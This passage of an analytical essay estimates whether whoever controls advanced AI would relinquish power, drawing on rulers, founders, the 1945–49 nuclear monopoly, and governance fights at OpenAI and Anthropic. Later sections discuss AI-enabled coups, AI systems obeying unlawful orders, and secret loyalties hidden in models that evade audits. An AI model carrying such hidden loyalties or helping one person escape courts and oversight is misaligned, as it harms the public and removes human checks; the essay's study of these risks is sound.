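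The historical record has much the same gap. Almost every ruler in it needed soldiers to obey him and officials to collect taxes, and even established autocrats such as Qaddafi could fall to an uprising. (The American nuclear monopoly after 1945, sometimes offered as a closer case, was a government's power over other countries.) Nobody can measure q for past rulers either, because when the threat of a coup restrains a ruler, there is no coup for historians to count. Jerry Rawlings admitted that he wanted to stay past his term limit in Ghana but knew he would fail, which is useful evidence because rulers rarely say such things.

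Those who attribute restraint to norms and character reply that rulers under similar constraints have behaved very differently, as Sulla and Caesar did. Only Sulla resigned the dictatorship, and a belief that the office was temporary could explain that difference more easily than fear of others.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because rulers with the same character can choose differently. If the threshold is 0.4, a ruler who estimates q at 0.38 stays and one who estimates it at 0.42 leaves. No historian could detect so small a difference in their circumstances. Two rulers might also face the same resistance but expect very different treatment in retirement.

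A better test is a pair of rulers in which the one with less to fear gave up more. Wangchuck and Gyanendra come close. Gyanendra faced an armed insurgency and an organized opposition, yet he took direct control of Nepal's government in 2005 and gave it up only when protests forced him to. Wangchuck faced neither and had been giving away power for years. If restraint depended only on the threat of resistance, Gyanendra would have given up more. Wangchuck's popularity explains part of the difference because it made retirement safer, but it also made staying in power safer. Personal values or better judgment about the future probably explain much of the rest.

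Norms can also restrain a ruler through other people. Fearon notes that citizens may defend democracy both because they believe in its rules and because they expect to be worse off under a dictator. A soldier who thinks a president must leave after two terms is more likely to disobey one who stays. The norm then raises q, and a cynical president may obey it as carefully as a sincere one. So evidence that norms matter does not always show that rulers restrain themselves.

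Larger datasets support the theory that resistance matters. Leaders of undemocratic regimes broke term limits about three times as often as leaders of democracies, and probably none of the 15 longtime personalist rulers discussed earlier gave up power voluntarily. But these comparisons exaggerate the effect of constraints on any one person, because rulers who badly want to stay, such as Stalin, spend years removing rivals who could constrain them.

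Rulers who inherited great power are a fairer test, because they did not have to destroy their rivals to get it. Wangchuck and Juan Carlos of Spain both inherited it and gave most of it away. But by a rough guess, only about 2 percent of European monarchs gave up power they could have kept, and many of the monarchs in that estimate had inherited their thrones. Their subjects expected them to reign until they died, so they felt less pressure to leave than a modern ruler might. Even so, their record suggests that most people who receive great power without fighting for it keep it.

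## Which reference class fits those who control advanced AI

The share of rulers who left power willingly ranges from nearly all of the early Roman dictators to almost none of the emperors and longtime personalist rulers. To apply this record to people who control advanced AI, we have to decide which of these groups they resemble.

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in the nineteenth century. Suppose that nine out of ten English people who move to Madeira become less healthy, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both figures can be correct, but they support opposite answers about whether he should go. The same difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem, can arise in any prediction about one person, because everyone belongs to countless classes with different rates.

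Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if reliable statistics on them existed. But each added detail leaves fewer cases. The sample of longtime personalist rulers probably had 15 members, and restricting it to those who also inherited power would leave too few to estimate a rate. A forecaster who stops narrowing at 100 cases may get a very different answer from one who stops at ten, and no rule determines which answer is right.

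Relying on judgment instead of statistics does not avoid the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every major account of probability, including those that treat a probability as a person's degree of confidence. Someone may think "a thoughtful engineer" quite likely to hand back power and "a billionaire who has never lost a vote" very unlikely to, even if both descriptions fit the same man.

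*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when there are many predictions to make at once, statistical methods can reduce the problem efficiently, but cannot solve it for an individual. An insurer can check its predictions against thousands of customers and change the classes that predict badly. Very few people will ever control the most advanced AI, so nobody will be able to test and correct the classes used for them in this way.

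### Using several classes at once

Forecasters usually work around the problem by combining classes. They decide which features of the case affect the outcome, find several classes that share some of those features, and weight each class by how well it fits. The weighted average of the rates is their starting estimate, which they adjust for any important difference the weights missed.

Forecasters should choose the features that define the reference class before looking at the rates. Otherwise an admirer of a company's founder can compare him to Washington, a critic can compare him to Stalin, and each will find a rate that confirms what he already thought. Forecasters should also avoid counting the same fact twice when they make the final adjustment. A forecaster who has already given extra weight to autocrats because no court can stop the person in question should not lower the estimate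 again for that reason.

The weights may still be wrong, but a critic can point to the number he disputes, which is hard to do with an overall impression.

### Who the controllers might be

Three kinds of people could plausibly come to control AI with nobody able to check them. The first are the heads of AI companies, who decide what their systems are trained to do and who may use them. They currently answer to courts, governments, investors and employees, so the question is how they would behave if those checks stopped working.

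Heads of government could also control advanced AI, since they can regulate an AI company, buy its services or take it over. The records of presidents and autocrats apply to them most directly. A president who took charge of AI during an emergency might also resemble a Roman dictator, but only if the emergency had a clear end and other officials kept their powers throughout.

The last, less visible group is the officials, military officers and engineers who have privileged access to AI systems and could secretly change them or use them for themselves. Nobody records the ones who hold back, just as nobody records garrison commanders who never attempt a coup, so any estimate for this group has to rely on evidence from the other groups.

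The two remaining classes that people might apply to AI are company founders and states with a decisive weapon. Founders are the obvious comparison for heads of AI companies, and the American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is the best-known example of a government with a weapon nobody else had.

### How founders lose their companies

Most founders do not run their companies for long. Wasserman (2011), in *The Founder's Dilemma*, analyzed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter still were when their companies went public.

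Few of the founders who left wanted to go. According to *The Founder's Dilemma*, investors and boards force four out of five founders to step down, and most are shocked when it happens. Wasserman (2012) gave similar figures from his own data in a later talk, *When Founders are Replaced*. After a little more than four years, half the founders had been replaced or had left by themselves, and the board had started the process in 73 percent of those cases. Of every 100 founders, then, 36 or 37 had lost the job on the board's initiative and 13 or 14 had left voluntarily. This fits with Harvard Business Review's *What Happens to a Startup When Venture Capitalists Replace the Founder*, which reports that investors replace between 20 and 40 percent of founders.

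Wasserman found that success made founders more likely to be replaced. The risk rose when the company finished its first product and again each time it raised money, because the company needed different skills and the new investors wanted seats on the board.

Founders accept this risk because they need the money. Wasserman (2015), in *The throne vs. the kingdom*, studied 6,130 American start-ups and found that they tended to be worth less when the founder kept control. Founders who trade board seats for investment usually do so while their companies are still too weak to do without the money, so their choice is not much like giving up power that nobody could take from them.

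Famous founders who kept control, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, make lasting control look much more common than it is. In *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?*, Broughman and Fried (2020) listed more than 18,000 start-ups that first received venture capital between 1990 and 2012, and studied a random sample of those that went public. They defined a founder as having weak control if the founder was chief executive, and strong control if the founders together also held at least 30 percent of the votes.

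| Founders' control | When the company went public | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 41% | 21% |
| Strong | about 7% | 2.5% |

These percentages cover only the companies that went public. Most successful start-ups are sold to another company instead, so a founder who has just taken his first venture capital is far less likely to end up with strong control of a public company. Broughman and Fried estimate his chance of doing so for at least three years at 0.4 percent.

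### Founders whom nobody can dismiss

The founders in these studies mostly lacked the votes to protect themselves. More founders now hold shares that usually carry ten votes each, while the public buys shares with one vote or none. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts how many American companies have this "dual-class" structure when they first sell shares. Among technology companies, the proportion rose from 7 percent (18 of 261) in 2000 to 48 percent (15 of 31) in 2025.

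Investors have had little reason to refuse these shares. Over the three years after listing, dual-class technology companies beat the market by an average of about 14 percentage points, according to Ritter, while technology companies with ordinary shares trailed it by 15. The special shares may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms.

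The largest example is SpaceX, which also develops AI models and went public in June 2026. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, report that Elon Musk is entitled to about 42 percent of the company's profits but controls more than 80 percent of the votes. SpaceX has told investors that nobody can remove Musk as chief executive without his consent, according to a Reuters report quoted in Open MIC's *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI*. The Council of Institutional Investors, which has long opposed shares with unequal voting rights, warns that they can entrench managers who fail to see that a company needs to change (cited in The Star's *From Meta to SpaceX*, 2026).

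Adams and Ferreira find no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies keep their jobs longer, although founders with this much voting power would be expected to. One explanation is that some founders step down under pressure even though they have the votes to stay, as *Ousted* (Aran and Pollman, 2023) describes. Falling share prices, legal trouble, angry employees and bad publicity can all make the job not worth keeping. Travis Kalanick resigned as head of Uber in 2017 after investors revolted, despite his strong voting position. Aran and Pollman say it is hard to measure how often founders step down this way, and note that some later return.

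A founder who controls the shareholder vote still depends on other people. His engineers can leave, lenders can refuse him money, and a court can fine or jail him. In the earlier model, q is the chance that resistance succeeds. For him, q is well above zero even when his shareholders can do nothing.

Founders can also give up the job while keeping control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin stopped running Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2019, but together they kept most of the votes and could still replace the board. Their departure fails the fourth test for relinquishment, as Nazarbayev's did in 2019. None of these studies counts how many controlling founders also give up their votes.

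Founders may part with their votes if someone pays them enough. Adams and Ferreira describe a theory in which shares with extra votes make this easier. With ordinary shares, a buyer has to purchase a large part of the company from a founder who knows its value better than anyone and can use that knowledge to hold out for too high a price. If the votes are concentrated in a few shares, the buyer needs far fewer of them, so there is less to haggle over. This gives founders a way to sell their power that dictators lack. But a founder will sell only if they value the money more than control, and a person with unchecked control of very capable AI might already be able to get anything a buyer could offer.

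### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It did not use them against the Soviet Union, although several prominent people wanted it to attack before the Soviets could catch up. People sometimes cite this as proof that the holder of an overwhelming weapon can show restraint.

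How overwhelming US nuclear weapons were depends first on how many there were. The US Department of Energy released official figures in 1993, but Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

| Year | DOE | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Even the higher figures overstate what the country could have done with its bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter from a book on how countries without nuclear weapons confront those that have them, describes the practical limits. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry the weapon, and they had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A team of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and not one crew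 hit its target. Over 303 practice runs, crews typically missed by almost two miles.

The Soviet Union could also have responded without nuclear weapons. It had about 175 divisions and could have raised 320 within a month of mobilizing, while the Western countries could muster about ten in Europe in March 1949. A policy document that President Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. American planners expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry slowly, and then mobilize a large army to take Europe back.

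US military planners doubted that atomic bombs alone would win a war against the Soviet Union. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes the Harmon Report, a 1949 study of possible atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. The report predicted that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but might unite the Soviet people and make them more willing to fight.

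Some people wanted to strike first anyway. Gentile describes a secret memo in which Admiral Ralph Ofstie called for a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the bomb tests at Bikini Atoll urged the United States to redefine aggression so that its forces could attack an enemy that was preparing to attack. The heads of the armed forces thought the president should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. According to Perkins (1994), the philosopher Bertrand Russell took a more conditional position, hoping the United States could use the threat of war to make the Soviets accept world government or international control of atomic energy.

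Two of the best-known calls for preventive war came too late to count, because the Soviets already had the bomb. General Orvil Anderson and Navy Secretary Francis Matthews made them publicly in 1950. The air force removed Anderson from his post. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) set out the argument for attacking soon, which was that the American lead would never again be so large.

Truman gave a moral and practical reason for refusing to start a preventive war. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile is wary of such recollections because he thinks Truman projected later ideas about deterrence onto the late 1940s, when military plans were about winning a war. But Gentile still thinks Americans' dislike of striking first helped keep preventive war from becoming official policy. Truman had also kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime,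 so a general couldn't have started such a war by himself.

The United States therefore had reasons of both principle and weakness to hold back, and we can't tell from this case which of them restrained it. In a war it would have lost its allies in Europe, at least for a time, and it might not have won. The Soviets were cautious but didn't simply obey. In June 1948, before they had a bomb of their own, they cut off the land routes to West Berlin, and they backed down only after an American and British airlift had supplied the city for almost a year.

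American conduct toward Japan is a less reassuring comparison. In August 1945 the United States was at war with a country that could barely defend its cities from the air, and within three days it dropped both of the atomic bombs it had ready. Truman's character can't explain why the United States used the bomb against Japan but not the Soviet Union, because he was president in both cases. Being at war with Japan explains much of the difference, and Japan's limited ability to hit back probably explains some of it.

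The United States did not give up its monopoly either. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but it would have kept its bombs until inspections were working, and the Soviets rejected the plan. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* argues that news of Soviet spying made it politically very hard for Truman to give up the weapon in return for a promise from Stalin, and concludes that he meant to use the monopoly for as long as it lasted.

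A single case of nuclear monopoly is not enough to estimate a rate. Adding earlier states with much better weapons than their opponents would give more cases, but a much worse impression of how such states behave. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed around 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50 men. The answer depends almost entirely on whether the reference class is states with a nuclear monopoly or states with far superior weapons.

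### The classes side by side

The table compares the five classes on the features that seem to matter most for whether someone gives up power.

| Class | Could others resist? | Need for people's cooperation | Legal accountability | Safety after leaving | How they got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-ruling autocrats | Rarely, short of revolt or war | High | Almost none | Often poor | Usually by defeating rivals |
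| Presidents at a term limit | Usually | High | Moderate to high | Usually good | Mostly by election |
| Early Roman dictators | Yes | High | Prosecution possible after leaving | Good | A consul chose them |
| Founders with voting control | Shareholders no, courts and staff yes | High | High | Very good | By building a company and keeping the votes |
| United States, 1945–49 | Abroad, by war; at home, by election | High | At home only | Good for the president, less clear for the country | Truman succeeded a president who had died |

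The head of an AI company today is most like a founder. He can expect a rich and safe retirement, which makes leaving easier. If he used AI to escape the control of courts and governments, he would become more like an autocrat, because fewer people could resist him and he would have more reason to fear prosecution if he gave up power. Founders who still have control are also less likely to give it up than founders in general, because most of those who would gladly have traded their voting control for money did so years earlier.

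A head of government could fall into either of the first two rows. In a country with working courts and a competitive opposition, the record of presidents at a term limit is a fair guide. It is much less useful if AI allows the president to ignore the courts and the opposition.

As the third column shows, the power holders in every class needed other people to use their power. Autocrats needed soldiers, founders needed engineers, and Truman needed aircrews and the people who assembled the bombs. If the controllers of advanced AI needed far fewer people, every class in the table would differ from them in the same way, and weighting couldn't correct for that because it only adjusts for differences between classes.

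### What the weights do to the answer

An example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose that rulers whom nobody can remove give up power 2 percent of the time, founders with voting control 20 percent, and presidents at a term limit 70 percent. The first figure is close to the rough estimates for emperors and kings, and the last is McKie's rate of compliance. The middle figure is a guess, between the 13 or 14 percent of founders who had volunteered to leave after about four years and the 27 percent of departures that founders had started themselves.

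If r is the rate for each class and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1, the combined estimate is:

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃

| View of the person in control | Autocrat (2%) | Founder (20%) | President (70%) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could resist him | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 7% |
| Most checks have failed | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 14% |
| Most checks still work | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 41% |

Two people could therefore accept the same history and reach estimates of 14 and 41 percent. More research on autocrats would do little to narrow that gap. Raising the autocrats' rate from 2 to 5 percent adds less than 2 points to the 14 percent estimate, but moving a tenth of the total weight from autocrats to presidents adds almost 7. Presidents already account for half of the 14 percent, with only a tenth of the weight.

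Someone who gives presidents a weight of 0.5 also assumes that the person who controls AI still faces the kind of checks presidents face. If that person's power is unchecked, 41 percent is almost certainly too high.

The three rates also measure different things. The presidents' rate covers one decision on a known date, the founders' figures cover the first few years of a company, and the autocrats' rate covers everything a ruler did until he left or died. The presidents' rate also counts restraint rather than giving up power. A careful forecaster would first define the event to predict, such as handing over control within ten years, and then convert each rate to match, but the published figures are too sparse to do that well.

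Weights can change as evidence comes in. Suppose each weight is the chance that the person belongs to that class, and he passes up a clear opportunity to hand over power. In this example, autocrats pass up such an opportunity 98 percent of the time and presidents only 30 percent, so his refusal makes it more likely that he is like an autocrat. Multiplying each weight by the chance of a refusal in that class, then rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, changes them from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03. The estimated chance that he hands over power at the next opportunity drops from 14 to about 9 percent. An estimate that started at 41 percent drops to about 27. The calculation assumes that each opportunity is a fresh decision, so it probably understates how much one refusal raises the chance of another.

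### Is the case too new for any class?

Some people reject the use of any reference class because nobody has ever controlled anything like advanced AI. They argue that if the feature that made past rulers give up power is missing, an average of past rulers is worse than no estimate, because it looks more precise than it is.

The usual reply is that without base rates we have only intuition, which relies heavily on a few famous examples. Novelty is also easy to claim. In 82 BC a Roman could have correctly said that no earlier dictator resembled Sulla. Someone relying on the record of the early dictators would still have correctly predicted that Sulla would resign, but would later have been wrong about Caesar. Comparing both men with others who had seized Rome by force would have given a better warning.

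This reply underrates a third option, reasoning about causes. In the threshold model, weaker resistance means fewer departures, so the departure rate for people with fully unchecked power should be lower than for similar people whom others could resist. A weighted average can't reflect this, since it can never fall below the lowest rate being averaged. But the model doesn't show how much lower the true rate is.

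Intuition about a particular person can still count for something. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to combine such a hunch with a base rate, using the example of an editor who has to predict how well a book will sell. Let b be the base rate, h the hunch, and c a number from 0 to 1 for how well hunches of this kind have predicted outcomes in the past. The corrected estimate is:

b + c(h − b)

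Suppose an employee who has worked with the head of an AI company for years is 60 percent sure that he would hand back power. With a base rate of 14 percent and c at 0.2, the estimate rises to 23 percent. If her hunches had no predictive value, it would stay at 14 percent. Nobody has measured c for predictions about who will give up power, but it is probably low. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from political experts and reported in 2005 that simple statistical rules had done better. The employee has also seen her boss only while other people could still stop him.

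## What AI changes, and how AI developers have acted so far

Every ruler, president and founder discussed so far needed other people to carry out his orders, and those people could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. Someone whose AI systems did the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would have far fewer people to persuade, pay or frighten. If past rulers held back partly because they needed people, their record is a poor guide to what such a person would do.

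### What the argument assumes

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Needing other people has limited what rulers could do.
2. AI will be able to do most of those people's work.
3. The AI systems will obey one person or a small group, even when the orders are unlawful.
4. Nobody else will have AI that could stop them.

There is good historical evidence that needing other people limits what rulers can do. Regime insiders carried out most of the unconstitutional removals of dictators that Svolik studied, and Pinochet left office after his own junta refused to overturn a vote. But a ruler's dependence on people gives them only a chance to resist. Millions of people worked for Stalin until he died, many of them afraid of what the others would do to them if they stopped.

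The number of people a ruler needs matters a great deal. Suppose an unlawful plan needs n people, any one of whom could stop it by refusing or by exposing it. If each goes along with probability a, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is:

aⁿ

If each person has a 99 percent chance of going along with a ruler's plan, a plan that needs everyone's cooperation survives 37 percent of the time with 100 people and 90 percent of the time with ten. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't in practice. Forethought notes that coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution. Still, a ruler who needs fewer people has fewer who might refuse.

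Whether AI can replace those people depends on the job. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that their argument depended on AI far more capable than any that then existed, and that many researchers thought such AI plausible within five to ten years. They estimated that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Since then, AI companies have made automating their own research an explicit aim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI.

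Physical work is harder to automate than office work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but robots that match people at every task would need much more progress. A ruler might therefore automate his ministries well before his infantry. He might not have to automate the whole army, because past coups have often needed only a small part of one.

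The claim about obedience is probably the least certain. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and they expect strong pressure to make systems follow the law, especially in armies and governments. They worry that this pressure will fail because a president or chief executive has ordinary reasons to want an obedient system. He also has real authority, so engineers may struggle to specify when a system should disobey him. In a war or another emergency, a government might deploy systems before anyone had decided when they should disobey.

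A system might also appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. According to Forethought, building such a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025. It expects this to become easier as AI takes over more of the development work and fewer people see how each new system is built. Detection methods will improve too, and nobody knows whether they will improve faster than the ability to hide such loyalties.

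There is better evidence that few people will control the strongest systems. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Costs are rising, a government might merge several projects into one, and companies use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could become a large gap in ability. Senior executives could also end up with access that their own employees lack.

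Even if all four claims hold, the person in control might still give up his power because he thought that was right. But he would have a freedom to choose that almost no past ruler had, so the restraint of rulers who needed soldiers and officials would be weak evidence of what he would do.

### The debate over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for public release. The UK's AI Security Institute found in tests that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on its own. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers, and partners in Project Glasswing, which let organizations such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

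Supporters of this decision thought it gave defenders a useful head start, since other developers would probably build similar models soon. Critics worried that a model like Mythos reduces the number of people and the skill needed to cause serious disruption, which makes refusal a weaker check. They also worried that a private company was choosing who could use a capability that mattered to whole countries, without agreed criteria or accountability to voters.

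Both sides have a point, because limiting access to a dangerous model often conflicts with spreading power. Anthropic gave up sales but not power when it held Mythos back, since it and its chosen partners had a model that others lacked. Publishing the model would have spread that power widely, including to criminals. Forethought recommends sharing advanced capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has them alone. Glasswing partly did this, although Anthropic picked the groups.

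Access has since widened. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", describes two versions of one model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to the public, while cybersecurity and biomedical organizations can apply for access to Mythos.

### Would rivals, refusals or suppliers stop an AI owner?

An obvious objection is that every developer has competitors. Anthropic's lead did not last long. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, after a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. Davidson and his co-authors accept that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but they think it would be serious even with several.

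Rivals abroad also protect foreigners better than they protect a ruler's own citizens. The United States limited what Stalin could do outside the Soviet bloc, but it could do little about how he governed within it. Rival AI companies at home are a better safeguard if citizens, courts and legislatures can use their systems, but they help less if one government controls all the companies.

A second possible check is the AI itself, if developers build it to refuse unlawful orders. This could work better than relying on human soldiers, because an AI has no family or career that someone could threaten. It could also fail more completely. Soldiers decide individually whether to obey, though they watch what the others do, while copies of the same AI system will probably all make the same decision.

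Suppose that a system refuses an unlawful order 90 percent of the time. If copies of it fill the whole army, there is a 10 percent chance that the whole army obeys. Now suppose that k independently built systems each control a part of the army that the ruler can't do without, and that each refuses with probability r. The chance that none of them refuses is:

(1 − r)ᵏ

With three such systems, the chance falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because developers use similar methods and data, and a president who can pressure one supplier can pressure all three. Using several systems would still reduce the risk, and Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several providers and that no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends auditing systems for secret loyalties, with security that even a company's own senior executives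 can't get around.

The harder problem is deciding when a system should refuse. Military AI now follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for staying within the law. To act as a check, a system would sometimes have to disobey a commander who insisted that his order was legal. Many people who fear an AI that obeys a president too readily would also fear one that mistakenly overrules an elected president. A narrow rule against helping anyone seize power is easier to defend than a general permission to disobey, but it would be hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when people disagree about who is seizing power.

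AI owners also depend on chips, electricity and money. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year from the end of September 2026. Suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay the rent. Zinner adds that these terms don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

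This is a strong check on a company today, since a developer that lost its suppliers would soon lose its customers too. It would be weaker against someone the courts couldn't restrain, which is the situation that matters most. Such a person could ignore contracts, and chips already in a data center keep working after a supplier cuts off new ones. A head of state might take over the data centers and power stations. He would still need new chips eventually, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, so foreign governments would keep some influence over him.

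AI could make it safer to give up power, but also safer to keep it. Many rulers stayed because they expected a successor to jail or kill them. A person whose AI systems could protect him for life would have less to fear from leaving, which raises the value of leaving in the stay-or-leave model. But safety alone has rarely been enough to make a ruler want to leave. Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept their votes at Alphabet, though they could have given them up without any danger to themselves.

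Another difficulty is that a retired ruler would still hold a lot of power if his AI guards could defeat anything his successor sent against them. He might pass the four tests for relinquishment if the guards could only protect him from physical harm and could not follow his orders to do anything else. He would then need to trust that nobody could alter the guards, and the public would need assurance that this included him.

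Forethought argues that leaders who don't know which of them will come out ahead all have good reason to support limits that would bind the winner. If so, rivals have reason to agree on limits before any of them has unchecked power, while each can still punish the others for breaking them.

### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

AI developers' record is far too short to give a rate. If leaders at two companies had both kept control that they could have given up, the formula used earlier for 15 longtime rulers would mean that the true rate at which leaders give up control could be anywhere from zero to about 78 percent. We would learn little about unchecked power even from a hundred such cases, because courts, competitors and employees can all resist the leaders of today's AI companies. News coverage also favors conflicts over limits that leaders quietly accept. The cases are more useful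 for seeing which checks hold when someone challenges them.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board controlled the for-profit company later created under it. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking investors, and did so in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its main investor, and within five days the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

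The board used its clear legal right to limit Altman's power and lost, because it could not run the company without its staff. This supports the claim that leaders depend on people's cooperation, but here the employees' power to refuse protected the chief executive from the board that was meant to check him. The employees had their own reasons to want him back, including a planned share sale that would have made many of them rich.

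The employees' threat to leave would have mattered much less if AI systems could have done their jobs. The outcome would then have depended on whether the systems took instructions from the board or from Altman. Automation helps whoever controls the systems in practice, who may not be the person with the legal right to control them.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues that the directors also set back their own cause. Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left, and several leading safety researchers later followed. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call directors who can overrule investors for the sake of a company's mission "self-appointed mission guardians". They find only one company that had such directors before OpenAI and Anthropic, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. In 2021, its independent directors refused to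 renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The next year, the parent company, Unilever, overrode them and gave the Israeli company permanent rights.

### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. According to Gioino, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions that bear on safety.

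In this case outside officials limited what OpenAI's leaders could do, and the limit held. The leaders did not volunteer for it, and they still got much of what they wanted, including a structure that makes it easier to raise money. It is less clear that the Foundation would ever act against Altman. Nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Gioino reports that Altman selected the current board himself. Fried does not expect the directors to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it made selling shares to the public difficult.

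Elon Musk tried to undo the change in court. He had helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, and he accused Altman and his deputy, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. Musk wanted both men removed and the for-profit company dismantled, and OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion (Ruwitch, 2026).

On May 18, 2026, a jury took about two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that the evidence was strong enough for her to "dismiss on the spot". The jury never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion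 OpenAI loss* (2026). Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal.

The case therefore did not settle whether Altman and Brockman betrayed the nonprofit. It showed that their power had limits, since two of the most powerful people in AI had to defend their jobs before a jury and could not have ignored an order to leave. However, it took a billionaire with a competing AI company to bring the case, and he sued too late.

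### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and had more freedom than OpenAI's leaders to design the limits on their own power. They created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The number of Anthropic directors the trust could elect grew in stages, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board.

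The trust soon lost that majority in practice, without anyone having to take it away, because it left a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break most ties.

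Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, sets out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
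| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Zinner explains that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote decides the other three, so the founders can choose those three by themselves. Before the offering, holders of common shares elected two directors and investors with preferred shares elected one. The offering therefore strengthened the founders' position but left the trust with its majority.

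People disagree about how much the trust can limit the founders. It can remove the directors it elects, and a majority of directors can normally replace a chief executive. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz thinks the new terms allow the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, can overrule it whenever their staff side with them, as OpenAI's staff would have sided with Altman in 2023.

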